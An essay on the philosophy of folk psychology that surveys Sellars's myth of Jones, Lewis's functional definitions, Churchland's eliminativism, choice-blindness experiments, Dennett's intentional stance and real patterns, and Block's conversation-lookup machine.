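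Smaller recent studies are also hard to reconcile with the idea that young children's gaze simply follows other people's beliefs. *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children* (2025) included 34 neurotypical children, who looked towards the expected place more often than chance when the agent had a false belief but not reliably when she had a true one, although true beliefs ought to be at least as easy to follow. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* (2025), 18-month-olds who were waiting for a hidden object to appear looked towards the place where it really was, whatever the agent believed. The researchers were measuring the infants' memory, not their predictions, but the result illustrates that a child who looks at a box may be thinking about the object rather than anyone's mind.

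A child might pass every test without having the concept of a belief. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reviews several alternative explanations. The child may follow a rule that people go to where they last saw something, much like the rules Povinelli and Vonk proposed for chimpanzees. Or she may keep track of where the agent last encountered the object, which Butterfill and Apperly call "registering" its location. In *minimal theory of mind*, they distinguish tracking beliefs from representing them as beliefs. A child could track beliefs by quite simple means, and get by until a task involved a subtler case, such as someone mistaking an object they see for something else.

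None of the infant experiments separates perception from fast inference, but their design shows why a belief would be so hard to see. When the woman comes back, she faces two closed boxes, and the scene looks the same whether or not she watched the toy move. An observer who knows what she believes must be relying on something that happened earlier and can no longer be seen.

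## How a theoretical state can come to be reported directly

Other people may have to work out whether Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but Joe doesn't seem to. If we ask him, he answers at once, without reviewing his own behaviour for evidence. This is hard to explain if "believes" refers to a hidden cause of what people do, because we would then expect people to need the same evidence about their own beliefs as about anyone else's.

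In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told a story about how people could start with a word for a hidden cause and end up able to report that cause in themselves.

### Jones and his theory

The story begins in prehistory, among people who have no words for thoughts or feelings. Their language, which Sellars calls "Rylean" after Gilbert Ryle, describes only public things such as rocks, berries and what people do. They can talk about dispositions, because they can say what would happen if something else happened. They can also say what someone's words mean and whether they are true, and they have begun to form rough theories about why things that look alike behave differently.

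Then a genius called Jones notices that people often talk their way through what they are doing. A hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it. But hungry people who say nothing find and eat food just as intelligently. Jones proposes that the same kind of inner episode, something like saying the sentence silently, causes the behavior in both cases. He calls these episodes thoughts, and holds that speaking aloud is the last stage of a process that begins with one.

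Jones models thoughts on speech, so thoughts, like sentences, can be about berries and can be true or false. He also explains that the likeness is limited, since inner speech makes no sound and no hidden tongue produces it. He knows nothing about brains, although thoughts may turn out to be brain events.

At this stage, thoughts are as theoretical as molecules. Suppose Tom sees Dick set off silently for the river with a basket, and concludes that Dick is thinking the berries there are ripe. Dick can apply the theory to himself too, but he has to use the same evidence, the basket and the direction he is walking.

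Jones then trains Dick to report his own thoughts. He applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that the berries are ripe" and Dick's behaviour strongly supports this, and frowns when it doesn't. Eventually Dick can say fairly reliably what he is thinking without watching what he does, presumably sometimes before he has done anything that Tom could use as evidence. A language that people had used only for theorising has, as Sellars puts it, "gained a reporting role".

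Dick now has privileged access to his thoughts, since nobody else can report them in this way, but he can miss some and be wrong about others. Sellars holds that Dick has learnt to respond to a thought by saying that he has it, and denies that this access is a kind of inner seeing.

Jones's thoughts are events, whereas Joe's belief that there is beer in his fridge lasts even while he is asleep. To cover beliefs and desires, Jones's theory would also have to include lasting states that give rise to thoughts and actions. Jones could then train people to report those states too.

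### What "theoretical" describes

Learning to report his thoughts changes what Dick needs before he can claim to have one, but it need not change the thoughts themselves. "Theoretical" therefore describes how people support a claim at a particular time, not a special kind of thing. Rozeboom also drew the line between observed and inferred relative to a person and a time. For example, astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted part of the sky and saw it. Training can have a similar effect without a new instrument. A medical student works out from the timing of a murmur that a heart valve is leaking, while an experienced cardiologist may just listen and report the leak.

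Sellars therefore warned that calling our concepts of thinking theoretical would be very misleading, although he thought comparing them with theories explained a lot about them. Dick's behaviour remains evidence of his thoughts even after he can report them without relying on it, because Jones uses it to tell whether Dick has learnt to report them correctly.

According to *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument*, Ausonio Marras thought the story was incoherent, and Roderick Chisholm and Timm Triplett thought it was too implausible to take seriously. It is hard to imagine people who argue about whether a remark is true but have no idea that anyone thinks. However, Sellars was attacking the view, which goes back to Descartes, that we can get the idea of a mental state only from our own minds. Since that is a claim about what must be so, he only needed a story that could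 be true to refute it.

That is not enough to conclude that our own words work like Jones's. Nobody explicitly teaches children a theory of the mind, and most parents could not state one. In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) suggest that a defender of the story could reply that people may use a theory without being aware of it, much as they follow rules of grammar that they could not write down.

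### Defining several words at once

David Lewis agreed that nobody invented beliefs to explain behaviour. But he thought the story of Jones could still be a "good myth", in the sense that our words for mental states mean what they would mean if the story were true. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) shows how a theory could give several new words their meanings at once.

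A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and X fired three shots through the French windows. His listeners know nothing about X, Y and Z except what he has said. Suppose they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard respectively did what he said X, Y and Z did, and that no other three people fit the story. They must conclude, without any further guess, that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

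For mental words, the story consists of platitudes about what causes mental states and what those states cause, which everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Functionalists replace the mental words in them with variables, as we saw with Joe and his beer. Lewis's method also tells us how to find out what the variables stand for. Suppose, to keep things small, that these are the only platitudes about a boy and a freezer:

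- Seeing someone put ice cream in the freezer puts him in state X.
- Going all day without anything sweet puts him in state Y.
- X and Y together make him open the freezer, and neither does so alone.

By definition, X is his belief that there is ice cream in the freezer and Y is his desire for something sweet. Now suppose that a neuroscientist with an impossibly good scanner finds two patterns in his brain, P and Q:

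| | He saw the ice cream go in | He didn't see it go in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing sweet all day | P and Q; he opens the freezer | Q only; he doesn't |
| He has just had cake | P only; he doesn't | Neither; he doesn't |

If P and Q together also cause him to open the freezer, P fills the role of X and Q fills the role of Y, so P is his belief and Q is his desire.

A real list of platitudes would be much longer, and some of them would be wrong, so Lewis requires only that most of them hold. If P sometimes occurs when the boy has merely heard the freezer door, it may still come close enough to filling the role. But suppose the neuroscientist had found a single pattern that grew stronger both when the boy saw the ice cream and when he went without sweets, and that made him open the freezer once it was strong enough. He would behave the same way in all four situations, but nothing in him would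 fill X's role or Y's. On this account, either all the mental words refer to something or none do, so the boy would have neither the belief nor the desire.

Lewis also thought in 1972 that if two different trios fitted the detective's story, "X", "Y" and "Z" would name nobody. In a similar case with two burglars, Rozeboom let the name refer to both. Rozeboom's view seems better for minds. If the boy's brain had a spare copy of P that worked the same way, it would be strange to conclude that he no longer believed there was ice cream in the freezer.

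### Whether the theory could be false

If mental words get their meaning from a theory, they might name nothing, because the theory might be false. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that we should take this possibility seriously. One of the everyday laws he writes out is that if someone wants something, believes that a certain action would bring it about and is able to take that action, she will take it unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way of getting what she wants. Churchland thinks such laws have the same form as laws of physics, except that they relate people to propositions, while laws of physics relate objects to numbers.

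He then argues that the theory has a poor record. It does almost nothing to explain why we sleep, what mental illness is, how a fielder catches a ball on the run or how babies learn before they can talk. It has hardly improved in more than two thousand years, and we are not noticeably better than Sophocles at using it to explain what people do. Over the same period, its use has narrowed, since people once also applied it to nature, explaining storms by the anger of the sea. Finally, it has no clear connection with neuroscience, chemistry and evolutionary biology, which increasingly fit together. He compares it to alchemy at the time modern chemistry was taking shape.

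These complaints vary in strength. A theory of the tides can leave out earthquakes without being false, and beliefs and desires may never have been meant to explain sleep. A lack of progress may only mean that the theory already does what people want from it. The lack of connection with neuroscience is more worrying, because folk psychology and neuroscience are both about what causes our behaviour. Even so, Churchland concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

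The story of Jones weakens the claim that each of us simply knows he has beliefs. If Jones had taught that spirits whisper to people before they act, and had trained Dick to report the whispers, Dick might have reported them as confidently as he reports his beliefs. Churchland holds that judgements about our own minds are learnt responses and are only as good as the concepts they use. He compares our certainty that we have beliefs to people's former certainty that they saw the sphere of stars turning overhead.

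Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, accept that folk psychology is a theory and could be false of something. The Taj Mahal, for instance, has no beliefs or desires because the theory is false of it. But they think the theory describes roles and leaves open what fills them. This makes the evidence that it is true of us unusually strong, and they expect a complete neuroscience to incorporate beliefs and desires instead of eliminating them.

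The boy's behaviour shows why this is plausible. A single pattern could explain his trips to the freezer, but he can also tell his sister that there is ice cream there. He can do this even when he has just had cake, but not when he is longing for something sweet and hasn't seen the ice cream. The single pattern might be about equally strong in both cases, so something else in him must explain the difference. The more varied his behaviour is, the harder it is to explain without separate states for what he has learnt and what he wants.

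Churchland had already answered this kind of defence. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. A late defender of alchemy could have said that "ensouled by mercury" just meant being in whatever state makes a thing reflect light, melt when heated and combine with other things in certain ways. Metals do all this, so alchemy would have been basically right. The warning is fair, but this defence saves alchemy by giving up most of what alchemists said, including that the spirits were immaterial. A defence of belief that only required some difference between the boy before and after he saw the ice cream would have the same flaw. We therefore need to know how much the platitudes imply about what goes on inside people.

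### What would follow if it were

Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, recalls arguing in 1990, with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon, that the platitudes claim quite a lot. Their example was Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau has long believed that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. Common sense allows that he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and it assumes that there is generally a fact about which he used.

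In some artificial neural networks, there may be no fact about which belief led to a conclusion. The network stores everything it has learnt across the same connections, so no separate part of it is the belief about the hotel. If our memories work like this, common sense seems to be wrong about beliefs. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that a belief was a cause if the person would not have acted without it. Stich replied that this test fails when another belief would have had the same effect. Clouseau might have relied only on the train, but if he hadn't known about it, he would have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion.

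By 1991, though, Stich no longer thought that such discoveries could show that there are no beliefs. People can be wrong about a thing that exists, as they were when they thought the stars were fixed to a turning sphere. To get from "many common-sense claims about beliefs are false" to "there are no beliefs", we would need to know how wrong a theory has to be before its terms refer to nothing. If a few mistakes are enough, then hardly anything exists, because nearly every theory contains some. If a term can keep its reference through any number of mistakes, then perhaps "phlogiston" refers to oxygen, and phlogiston exists.

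Stich suspects that our intuitions about what words refer to were never meant for badly mistaken theories and don't settle what the terms in such theories refer to. If so, and if common sense is as mistaken as eliminativists think, the statement that there are no beliefs is neither true nor false. He adds that even if the statement were true, it would be uninteresting, because its truth would depend on which of many possible links between words and things we happen to call "reference".

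He admits that he lacks data for his guess about people's intuitions. But he seems right that asking whether beliefs exist adds little once we know the facts. If neuroscientists found that no separate state of Clouseau's brain was his belief about the hotel, they would have learnt something important about him. We would then have to decide whether to keep using the word "belief" for what they had found.

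Stich and Ravenscroft also question whether folk psychology is the kind of thing that can be false. If "folk psychology" means the platitudes, it makes claims, and Churchland can attack them. But it might mean whatever in our heads enables us to predict one another. That could be just a set of instructions, and instructions, like a recipe for bread that doesn't rise, can work badly without being false.

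### A model that people use in different ways

Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, suggests that our skill with beliefs and desires is more like skill with a scientific model than knowledge of a theory. A biologist may study natural selection by imagining populations that differ in a single gene. She makes a claim about the world only when she says that some real moth population resembles the imagined ones in certain respects. Two biologists could use the same model, one treating it purely as a device for getting predictions and the other as a faithful map of what happens inside the population. Godfrey-Smith calls these different "construals" of the model.

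In the same way, two people who wonder why a friend has resigned may put together a profile of her in which she wanted more time at home, expected to lose her job anyway and was afraid of her manager. They can do a lot with this profile before they need to ask how closely it matches anything inside her, and usually they never ask. This would explain how Joe's neighbours can agree on what he believes even though philosophers disagree about what a belief is.

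It would also narrow Churchland's target. Neuroscientists might show that the model misdescribes the brain, and people could still use it to predict each other. But people who use the model can still be wrong. A mother who says that her son took the chocolate because he prefers it has used the model to make a claim about him. If he took it only because he thought the other tub was empty, she is wrong, however we interpret the model.

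### Asking people why they did something

Dick's training shows that people could report their own states without evidence from behaviour. But real people might instead interpret themselves much as Tom interprets Dick, only so quickly that they don't notice.

People may report their beliefs in another way. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that if someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the same things I would if they asked whether there will be one. Similarly, Joe thinks about his fridge and who has been in the kitchen, not about his mind. If Evans is right, Joe reports his belief by making up his mind about the beer, without observing the belief or inferring it from his behaviour.

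Saying why we did something is harder. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a collection of studies in which people got this wrong. In one, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it might have made a difference when asked directly.

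In another study, students memorised a list of word pairs. Those whose list included the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked to name a detergent. Across all the words tested, such pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

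People can also get the direction of an influence wrong. Students watched an interview with a teacher with a European accent, who acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, looks and mannerisms, and tended to think these had made them dislike him. But his accent and looks were the same in both versions, so his coldness had evidently made them dislike all three.

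Nisbett and Wilson thought that when people say what influenced them, they rely on everyday theories about what usually influences what. A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows supports this. Students read about a woman who had applied for a job and judged, among other things, how likeable and how flexible she was. The researchers varied details such as whether she had spilt coffee during an interview. The students' accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file and had only heard what kinds of detail it contained. For most of the judgements, neither group was right about what had actually influenced the students.

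These studies don't prove that every explanation was false. Ben Newell and David Shanks have argued that position may not have directly caused the shoppers' choices. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right, they may have compared each pair with the one before it, and someone who said she chose the last pair because it felt softer may have been right that it felt softer to her. No shopper could have discovered the effect of position from her own case, because it shows up only when we compare many shoppers.

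These studies are about the causes of choices and feelings. The shopper who said she liked the right-hand pair best was mistaken, at most, about why she preferred it. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues came closer to testing whether people know what they prefer. In 2005 they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the one they had not chosen.

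People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they later claimed to have noticed. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to look at the faces than when they had two or five seconds. To the researchers' surprise, they did no better when the two women looked less alike. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

Most people explained a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none, so his liking for earrings can't have made him choose her. The researchers also compared explanations of swapped and unswapped choices, and found them about equally detailed, emotional and confident. A fluent and confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that the reason it gives was the real one, though these results don't show that people invent their reasons when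 nobody has tricked them.

It is less clear whether these people were wrong about their preferences. A man who pointed at a face may have correctly expressed which one he found more attractive. His mistake came a few seconds later, when he failed to notice that he was holding the wrong picture, perhaps through a lapse of attention or of memory for faces. His preference may also have been slight. In a later experiment, when people who had missed a swap saw the same pair again, they were more likely than usual to pick the face they had first rejected. Accepting the wrong photograph may therefore have changed their preferences.

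Choice blindness also occurs with tastes. In 2010 Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked 180 shoppers in a supermarket to compare two jams or two teas. After each choice they secretly switched the samples, then had the shopper try the "chosen" one again and explain why it was better. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. But the shoppers had only just tried these products for the first time. Someone who had asked for chocolate ice cream every week for years would presumably notice if he got vanilla, and the experiment gives little reason to doubt what he says he wants.

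Lewis considered how reliable a theory of the mind should assume such reports to be. If it is part of the meaning of "wants" that people are never wrong about what they want, then anyone who sincerely misreported a want would have no wants at all, and on his account no beliefs either. He neither accepted nor rejected this strict version. The supermarket case makes it hard to accept, because a shopper who praises the wrong jam still wants to get home with her shopping. It is more sensible to treat the reliability of our reports as one platitude among many, which can sometimes fail while the others still hold.

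How often people are wrong also depends on how they arrive at their answers. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some of the choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had made them. These people noticed 80 per cent of the swaps. They may only have remembered the face better, since recalling a choice involves recalling what one saw. But their answers were much more reliable than those of people who explained themselves on the spot, which is roughly what we would expect if reporting our own states is a skill we learn, as Dick did.

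## The intentional stance

Godfrey-Smith thinks people can use a model of beliefs and desires to predict one another without asking how closely it matches anything inside them. Daniel Dennett goes further. He thinks that if we can reliably predict something by treating it as having beliefs and desires, then it really has them.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

A woman playing chess against a computer leaves a knight undefended as a trap. If the computer takes the knight, it will lose a rook a few moves later. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways of predicting what such a computer will do.

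Someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move by finding out its exact physical state and using the laws of physics to trace what happens in its circuits. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but nobody could keep track of so many variables. People take the physical stance towards computers mainly when something has gone wrong. For example, they can predict that the computer won't make a move because it isn't plugged in.

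She could also get the program and work through its instructions, assuming that every part of the machine works as designed. This is the design stance. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

Or she could take the intentional stance and ask what a sensible player would do in the computer's place, which takes her a few seconds. The computer is trying to win and has information about where all the pieces are, so it will probably notice the trap and leave the knight alone.

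The faster methods are also riskier. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly. Using the intentional stance, the woman often can't predict the exact move, but she can rule out most legal moves because only a few are worth considering in a typical position. Against a much stronger program, she may be unable to guess any particular move, but she can still predict that she will lose.

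Dennett was more cautious in 1971 than he was ten years later. He said that people could predict the computer's moves by ascribing beliefs to it, but not that it really had beliefs. He added that they would get the same predictions if they called these states "belief-analogues" instead.

### The procedure

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the intentional stance as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
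2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat on its left and some cheese on its right. It ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and it ought to want to eat and to avoid being eaten. We can therefore predict that it will go right without knowing anything about its brain or about how mice behave in mazes.

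Dennett's rule for the second step is to attribute to the agent a belief in every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, we won't readily believe him when he says he didn't know it was loaded. But he probably has no belief about how many people in the room were wearing glasses, though he could easily have counted them. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly think a shop is shut because he correctly believes that a friend told him so and that the friend is usually right.

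When we attribute desires to an agent, we start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever the agent thinks will help it get them. We also start by assuming the agent is perfectly rational, and lower our estimate of its rationality when it does something foolish.

Dennett accepts the circle between belief and desire that Chisholm and Geach pointed out, and says it is no accident. He thinks an animal's survival needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well are enough to tie its whole set of beliefs and desires to the facts.

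### Lecterns and thermostats

By 1981 Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this procedure predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He argues that this does not make everything a believer, and takes a lectern as his example. If the lectern were rational, believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would keep still, as lecterns do. But we already knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new power to predict it.

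A thermostat is a better candidate for having beliefs and desires. We can say that it turns on the boiler because it thinks the room is too cold and wants the room to be warmer. Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs, but he admits that even this credits it with too much. The same device attached to a water tank could control the water level, so very little about the device itself makes its states about temperature.

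Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognise people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. We also let it choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to find another job the device could do without being rebuilt, and more natural to say that its states are about the heat in this room. Dennett thinks real belief doesn't suddenly begin at any point in the series.

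That may be right about the later stages, but the first thermostat seems to fail the test that excluded the lectern. "It turns on the boiler when the temperature falls below 18 degrees" is as short as the story about what it believes and wants, and predicts just as much. Bennett would reserve talk of beliefs for behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* applies this condition to the thermostat, which fails because one simple mechanism covers everything the belief was meant to explain.

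Someone might apply this reasoning to us. Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians who know physics well enough to predict everything people do, particle by particle. We would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. If a thing is a believer only when nobody has a better way to predict it, we would be believers from our own point of view but not from theirs.

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose a Martian and a human both watch a woman answer the phone. Her husband says he will be home within the hour with his boss for dinner, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every movement along the way, including the car braking at a junction five miles off to avoid a collision.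 He would be amazed that the human could predict the arrival from one side of a phone call.

When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors, she could dial with a different finger or send an email instead, and the market would respond in much the same way. A Martian who knew only the physics of the call she made would not know this, so he would miss which details mattered. Dennett holds that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact.

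### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a general test for the kind of thing the Martians would miss. He shows six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program drew the same black and white bars in all six and then scrambled some of the dots. Anyone can see the bars in the clearest picture, which has 1 per cent noise, but nobody can see them in the one with 50 per cent noise.

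We can send someone any of these pictures by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. But we can describe the clearest one in far fewer bits, as bars ten dots wide with a short list of exceptions. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

The same test works for a record of choices. Suppose a boy visits an ice-cream shop 128 times and chooses between chocolate and vanilla on each visit. A full record takes 128 bits, one for each visit. If he took vanilla only four times, we could instead write "chocolate, except on visits 17, 58, 90 and 101". Each visit number takes 7 bits, because 2<sup>7</sup> is 128, so the four exceptions take 28. If we allow 20 bits for the rule and the number of exceptions, the whole description takes 48 bits instead of 128.

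As he takes vanilla more often, the saving shrinks. Fifteen exceptions bring the description to 125 bits, and sixteen bring it to 132, which is longer than the full record. The pattern is still there at sixteen, but listing the exceptions one by one is an inefficient way to describe them. If there were 20, we could number every possible set of 20 visits and give only the number of the right set. That would take about 77 bits, or 97 with the 20 bits for the rule. But if he chose by tossing a coin each time, we could almost never shorten the record, whatever method we used.

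Often we don't care about the exceptions. "He nearly always takes chocolate" is good enough for a parent ordering for him. A more careful observer might say that he takes chocolate unless his sister wants the last of it. This observer will make fewer mistakes, but has to find out each time how much is left and what his sister wants. Both the parent and the observer would make money betting against someone who guessed at random, and Dennett sees no reason to call one pattern real and the other an illusion.

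So far, the record fits a habit as well as a preference. The intentional stance simplifies the description much more when the behaviour is varied. On different days the boy may point at a tub, ask for chocolate in a restaurant, or push a chair across the kitchen to reach the freezer. As movements, these have almost nothing in common, but "he wants chocolate and thinks this is how to get it" covers all of them and many things he hasn't done yet.

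### A world with nothing hidden

Dennett's next example comes from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of squares, each on or off, that changes in steps. Its only laws are that a square with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next step, a square with exactly two on stays as it is, and any other square will be off.

One group of five squares, called a glider, changes shape and returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. People have shown that streams of gliders and other such groups could form a computer that can run any program, including one that plays chess. The computer would be enormous. By one estimate, a machine that contains such a computer and can also copy itself would take up about ten trillion squares.

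Anyone watching this machine could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to every square. But they would do far better to work out which groups of squares stand for which chess moves, and then ask what a good player would do next. They could make these predictions in their head, though the predictions would be less certain, since the program might play badly or a stray glider might damage it.

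Dennett points out that nothing in this world is hidden, since every square is visible and everyone knows the only law. If the machine is trying to win the queen, that is not an extra fact hidden behind the squares. Yet someone can look at every square and still miss it, just as someone can look at a coded message and see only letters.

This example suggests another answer to whether we observe beliefs or infer them. The watcher makes an inference, because she has to guess at an interpretation and test it against what happens, but she isn't inferring the existence of something she can't see. The comparison with people is imperfect, since most of what goes on in a person is out of sight, and a pattern in someone's behaviour always extends to things they haven't done. Still, the example shows that a belief could be hard to detect without being a hidden object.

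### Neither a hidden cause nor a fiction

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting the chair open, but we can use it to predict whether the chair will tip over. He contrasts it with a point he invented, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. Both points exist in the same sense, but only the centre of gravity is worth knowing about. He calls his position on beliefs a mild realism, because only some patterns in behaviour are really there.

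Rozeboom takes "prefers chocolate" to refer to whatever in the boy produces the pattern in his behaviour. For Dennett, the pattern is enough to make it true that the boy prefers chocolate, and what produces it is a separate question. He illustrates this with a second set of pictures, made by a program that scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced lines and then repeatedly sharpened the contrast. The resulting bars looked much like the first set, although the program never drew a clean bar and then added noise. Similarly, a fairly orderly set of beliefs might come from a brain in which nothing corresponds to each belief separately.

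Dennett does not rule out that the brain stores beliefs as something like sentences. In 1981 he thought some version of this idea would turn out to be correct. But in his view, if it turned out to be false, we would have been wrong about the brain, and Joe would still believe there was beer in his fridge.

It is less clear whether beliefs can be causes on this view. If a belief is a pattern in what someone does, it seems that it can't cause her to do it, as Guala said of preferences. Dennett thinks this defines causes too narrowly. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more of the people who pass it in New York come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the letters makes less difference than changing what people take them to mean. If a cause is something we can vary to change the result, beliefs are causes. That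 is a good reason to keep saying that people went in because they believed lunch was free. But it leaves open what was different in the passers-by before they reached the door, which is what Rozeboom wanted a word for.

Critics have also called Dennett a behaviourist. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) answered an essay titled "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism". Unlike Carnap, he doesn't try to translate individual beliefs into behaviour, since he assigns all of an agent's beliefs and desires together. He also differs from Carnap in needing the idea of what an agent *ought* to believe and do, which no description of movements contains. Schwitzgebel's pattern, unlike Dennett's, includes what people feel and think as well as what they do. But Dennett agrees with behaviourists that two things that would behave alike in every situation must have the same beliefs.

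### Davidson's and Lewis's rules for interpreters

The philosopher Donald Davidson also approached belief by asking how someone could interpret a stranger. His interpreter doesn't know the language of the people she meets, but she can tell which sentences they hold true and when. She may notice that a man accepts "Es regnet" mainly when it is raining. He might mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is sunny and be wrong nearly every time. Under Davidson's principle of charity, she should prefer interpretations on which people are mostly right. Without some such rule, she could give his words any meaning by attributing strange enough beliefs to him.

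David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974, asking how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean if we knew every physical fact about him. Two of Lewis's constraints on the answer resemble Dennett's procedure. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be the ones he ought to have, given the life he has led. Other constraints connect his beliefs with his language, so that what he says normally expresses what he thinks.

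Lewis's version of charity allows for reasonable mistakes. If Karl were a medieval farmer, we should expect him to believe that the sun goes round the Earth, because in his place we would have believed it too. An interpreter who only tried to make him right as often as possible would have to look for another meaning in his words. Dennett's rules are closer to Lewis's, since an interpreter who follows them works out what an agent ought to believe given what it has been in a position to learn.

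In *Interpretivism*, the philosopher Alex Byrne points out that Lewis was asking how the physical facts about Karl settle what he believes, not how anyone could find out. Byrne reads Dennett and Davidson as making the stronger claim that the truth about what a person believes can never go beyond what an ideal interpreter would conclude.

He argues against this claim with an ordinary case. A woman walking alone in a forest notices a rabbit in the long grass. She has seen plenty of rabbits, so she gives no sign of it, and by the end of her walk she has forgotten it. For a moment she definitely believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but she behaved exactly as she would have if she had missed it, so an interpreter who watched her whole walk could not tell whether she had held that belief.

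The obvious fix is to count what she *would* have done. If she had met a hunter a minute later, she would have mentioned the rabbit. But as Byrne says, the interpreter can't learn this by watching what she actually did. The fix also raises Armstrong's question about the rubber band again, and the answer presumably has to do with what was going on in the woman at the time. The objection is strong against the view that beliefs are patterns in actual behaviour. It is weaker against the view that the patterns include possible behaviour, but anyone who holds that view has to rely on something like Rozeboom's base to explain why the pattern extends to situations that never arose.

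Dennett and Davidson also disagree about how two interpretations of a person can differ when both work equally well. Davidson compares them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of stating the same facts. Dennett thinks they could lead to different predictions. For example, two people who know Ella may each predict her behavior well for years, treating their occasional mistakes as noise, until one expects her to take her own life and the other doesn't. Dennett holds that even if one of them turns out to be right, there may be no deeper fact that made that person's account of her the true one.

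This is plausible when people argue about whether Ella is ambitious, but much less so here. If she had been thinking about it silently for weeks, the person who expected it understood her better, no matter how well the other had predicted her restaurant orders. Dennett's conclusion seems to follow only if we count her behaviour and leave out her thoughts.

### Believers with the wrong insides

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that talks like a person but simply looks up its replies in a list. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might have the machine answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. After the judge replies, the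 machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth, and so on.

Block's imaginary machine could keep up a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He is arguing against a theory of intelligence, and he thinks older objections had already refuted behaviourism about belief. But the case also applies to Dennett's view, because the best way to predict what the machine will print is to treat it as a woman with Aunt Bertha's opinions about her nephew, and it seems wrong to say that the machine has any opinions.

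One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of these make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could go in 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Dennett replied along these lines in commenting on an early version of Block's paper. According to Block, Dennett favoured amending the definition of intelligence to the ability to respond sensibly without relying on a search that grows exponentially.

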